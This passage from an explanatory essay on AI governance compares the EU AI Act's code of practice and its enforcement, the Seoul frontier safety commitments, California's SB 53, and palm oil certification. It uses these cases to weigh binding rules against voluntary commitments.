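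The presumption applies only "to the extent that" a standard covers a duty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*. EN 18286 covers quality management for high-risk systems, so a company that follows it must still show separately that its training data meet the Act's requirements. The presumption also begins only when the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. The European Commission reviews the content first, according to its *General FAQ* on standards. Several EU officials also attend the drafting committee's meetings to keep the standards in line with the Act, though they do not write the text. A forum's consensus therefore has no legal effect until the Commission accepts it. Even that acceptance has little immediate value for EN 18286, because the duty the standard helps companies meet will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

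### What companies outside the code must do

Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, a developer outside the code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a "gap analysis" that compares the developer's measures with those in the code. Such developers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

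The code therefore still matters to Meta, which refused to sign it. If Meta follows the Commission's suggestion, it will have to explain every point on which it does less than the code recommends. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes an even closer link, saying the AI Office expects developers to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. The Act, however, requires only adequate means, which could differ from the code's.

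The European Commission promises to focus on whether companies that sign the code keep their commitments. It said it would treat companies with early gaps as acting in good faith, since some measures take time to introduce. According to the Commission, signatories have set up a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. Signing therefore gives companies a place in discussions about what the code means in practice.

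These discussions matter because some commitments are vague. Under Commitment 8, for example, a developer agrees to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment as lawyers interpret legislation, by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose. It then turns four kinds of responsibility (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) into a checklist. The code is voluntary, but because it needs this kind of interpretation, it has begun to work like a law.

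Signatories can still withdraw at any time. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, but a revised version applies only to companies that sign again. A company that dislikes a stricter revision can therefore decline it, and the people who revise the code will know this.

### Fines and the first year of enforcement

The Commission enforces these rules through the AI Office and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

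According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can impose a fine when a developer intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignores a request for information, or gives a false or misleading answer;
- fails to take a measure that the Commission has requested;
- denies the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate.

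A signatory that abandons a commitment under the code can be fined only if it has also failed to meet a duty in the Act, and the code is evidence of what that duty requires. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine is imposed, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

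For a year, developers faced no such risk. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and followed a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them.

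In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (reported in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing the European market would hurt a large developer more than most fines.

The threat of a penalty depends on having enough people to investigate. The new enforcement team has 38, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, though the two figures may not count the same jobs. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows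 how likely a penalty is.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

While the Commission gained powers over general-purpose models, legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| **Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models** | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
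| **Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| **High-risk systems such as recruitment software** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk systems built into regulated products** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators postponed the law partly because the technical standards were late. The standards committees therefore influenced its timing, although they have no authority to postpone a law.

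A less noticed amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU without the companies' signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati had pointed out this power in the original Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* shows the old paragraph beside its replacement. The Commission can still write common rules of its own if it finds a code inadequate, but it has already declared this code adequate, so that threat would be awkward to use. Developers will probably have more bargaining power over the next revision than they had over the first.

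The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, which would include a chatbot running on its maker's own model. The office can inspect premises, copy records and demand explanations from staff. If a company under investigation offers to change its conduct, the AI Office can, without any forum's involvement, make the offer legally binding and fine the company for breaking it.

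### The promises made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments had none of these mechanisms. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish risk frameworks by February 2025, and four more companies joined later. Each framework was to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

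By March 2025, the evaluation organisation METR had counted 12 companies with published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. These were 12 of the 20 companies that had promised one. xAI had published only a draft, and it missed its own three-month deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

The promise still seems to have had an effect. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A public promise with a deadline, which journalists and researchers could check, was enough to get many companies to produce a document.

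The Seoul commitments did not ensure that companies' safety frameworks were good. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 52%. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limits on acceptable risk and did not specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, even though the central promise in Seoul concerned intolerable risk.

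SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn how to measure their risks, so a low score may partly reflect the immaturity of the science. The scores also rate what companies wrote, and a company might take more or less care than its framework requires. But the 52% figure is hard to explain by immature science, because other companies were already using the practices that each company lacked.

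The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers a broader range of conduct, with similar results. In its July 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C− and both xAI and Meta a D. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, though outside reviewers assigned the grades.

Companies could also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision under which it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The provision shows the weakness of a voluntary promise, though the worry behind it is reasonable, since a firm that keeps an expensive promise may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law that applies to every competitor removes much of that disadvantage.

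### California makes the frameworks compulsory

California wrote part of the Seoul promise into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

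These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

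| | Seoul commitments | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must a company have a framework?** | Only if it signed | Under the code; others must meet the Act's duties by adequate means | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
| **Who checks?** | Outside researchers and journalists | The AI Office | The state attorney general |
| **Highest fine** | None | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation |
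| **Who decides how much risk is acceptable?** | The company | The company, subject to the AI Office's assessment | The company |

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to publish a framework and ignore it. The law doesn't require the framework to be ambitious and may even discourage ambition, because a developer that promises to stop work at a certain level of danger can now be penalized for continuing, while one that promises only to "consider" stopping has less to fear. Developers may revise their frameworks if they publish the changes and give reasons. Weaker promises in later versions could therefore mean that a company has become less careful about safety or more careful about legal risk.

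### What certification did for Indonesian forests

Researchers have measured the effect of a binding output most directly in palm oil. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, founded in 2004, brings together growers, traders, manufacturers, retailers, banks and campaign groups. Its members agree on a standard, and outside auditors check the plantations of growers who want certificates. No law requires growers to take part, but companies that have promised to use sustainable palm oil may refuse to buy from growers without a certificate.

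Losing a certificate can be expensive. In 2016 the Roundtable suspended the certification of IOI, a large Malaysian palm oil company, after complaints about deforestation in Indonesia. Unilever, Kellogg and Mars were among the customers that stopped buying from it. The Roundtable had no power to fine IOI, but the loss of customers put enough pressure on the company that it dropped its legal challenge to the suspension within weeks and submitted a plan to correct the problems.

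In *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (2018), Kimberly Carlson and colleagues studied whether certification protects forests, using satellite records of tree loss and fires from 2001 to 2015 across about 188,000 square kilometres of Indonesian plantations. They matched certified plantations with similar uncertified ones to estimate how much forest the certified ones would have lost without certification. Comparing all certified plantations with all uncertified ones would have been misleading, because a plantation that cleared its forest years ago has almost none left to cut and would show little deforestation whether or not it was certified.

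They found that certification reduced deforestation from an expected 9.8% of the remaining forest a year to 6.6%, a fall of about a third:

(9.8 − 6.6) / 9.8 ≈ 33%

This is a substantial effect for a voluntary standard. But certification did not significantly reduce fires or the loss of forest on peatland, where clearing releases especially large amounts of carbon. Matching adjusts only for differences that researchers can measure. If more careful growers were more likely to seek certification, some of the reduction may be due to their habits.

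The total amount of forest saved was small because growers with little forest left were more likely to join. A fall of 3.2 percentage points in the annual deforestation rate saves 320 hectares in the first year on a plantation with 10,000 hectares of forest, but only about three on a plantation with 100. Most certified plantations had little forest left, like the second, and by 2015 certified plantations together held less than 1% of the forest remaining in Indonesian oil palm plantations.

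These growers need not have acted in bad faith. A rule against clearing forest is easy to follow once the forest is gone, so they could gain access to careful buyers with little effort. Growers with the most forest left to clear had the most to lose and stayed out. Similarly, the companies that sign an AI code most readily may be those that already do what it requires, so even perfect compliance would show very little about the code's effect.

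### Does binding force weaken the text?

Members who know that a text will bind them have good reason to fight over each word. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. On this view, a forum's text can be ambitious only if it isn't binding, so conveners who insist on binding force will get a weak text.

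The earlier model of a forum writing a rule shows when that would matter. The existing rule is at 0.2, and every member must agree. Suppose that members will accept a binding rule of only 0.3, but will sign a voluntary declaration at 0.8 because they don't expect to follow all of it. Let *q* be the existing rule, *t* the new text and *c* the proportion of the promised change that members carry out. What they actually do is then

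*q* + *c*(*t* − *q*)

With full compliance, the binding text moves conduct to 0.3. If members carry out a tenth of the voluntary promise, the voluntary declaration moves conduct only to 0.2 + 0.1(0.6) = 0.26. If they carry out a quarter, it does more good than the binding text, moving conduct to 0.35. The two are equal when members carry out a sixth. A diluted binding text can therefore be worth having, but only if members would mostly ignore the voluntary alternative.

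Many of the same companies faced both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so comparing the two gives some idea of what happens in practice. The code is no weaker on the main point, since both texts commit companies not to proceed with a model whose risks they cannot keep acceptable. The code is stricter on testing because it normally requires independent evaluators, while under the Seoul commitments companies agree only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

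The code is more binding than the Seoul commitments, and fewer of the same companies joined it. Of the 16 that made the original commitments, eight have signed the whole code, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and seven have signed neither. Some of the seven may have no model that the code's stricter rules would cover, or little business in Europe. But Meta, which develops advanced models and sells in Europe, refused to sign.

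Voluntary texts also get weaker during drafting. While drafting unenforceable guidance, the Partnership on AI dropped its request that platforms publish their error rates, and the New Delhi declaration gained the support of the United States and China through general wording. Legal force therefore cannot be the only reason texts lose their strictest provisions. A company may resist a voluntary promise because campaigners will quote it later, or because the company expects legislators to copy it into law, as California did with safety frameworks.

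Those who favour binding outputs argue that people with little money and few staff should spend their time where it can change something. For example, Access Now left the Partnership when it saw little change, while a representative with serious doubts about the EU process stayed to defend its minimum standards. The argument makes sense, but attendance figures don't prove it, since the UN Dialogue, whose summary binds nobody, received more written submissions than the EU process had participants.

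Making an output binding also makes participation more valuable to members who are already strong. Google and Microsoft had little reason to send confidential papers to national governments about a text they could ignore. The more a rule will cost a company, the more it can justify spending to change it, but a campaign group's budget doesn't grow to match. A convener who makes an output binding without improving access to the drafting may increase the influence of the richest members.

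A binding rule from outside a forum can also override its decisions. In the Ethiopian district of Diga, officials had to meet the central government's conservation targets, but nothing obliged them to act on the priority farmers gave to termites. Making the platform's decisions binding would not have helped the farmers while officials controlled those decisions. The farmers first needed either a majority on the platform or a change in the targets.
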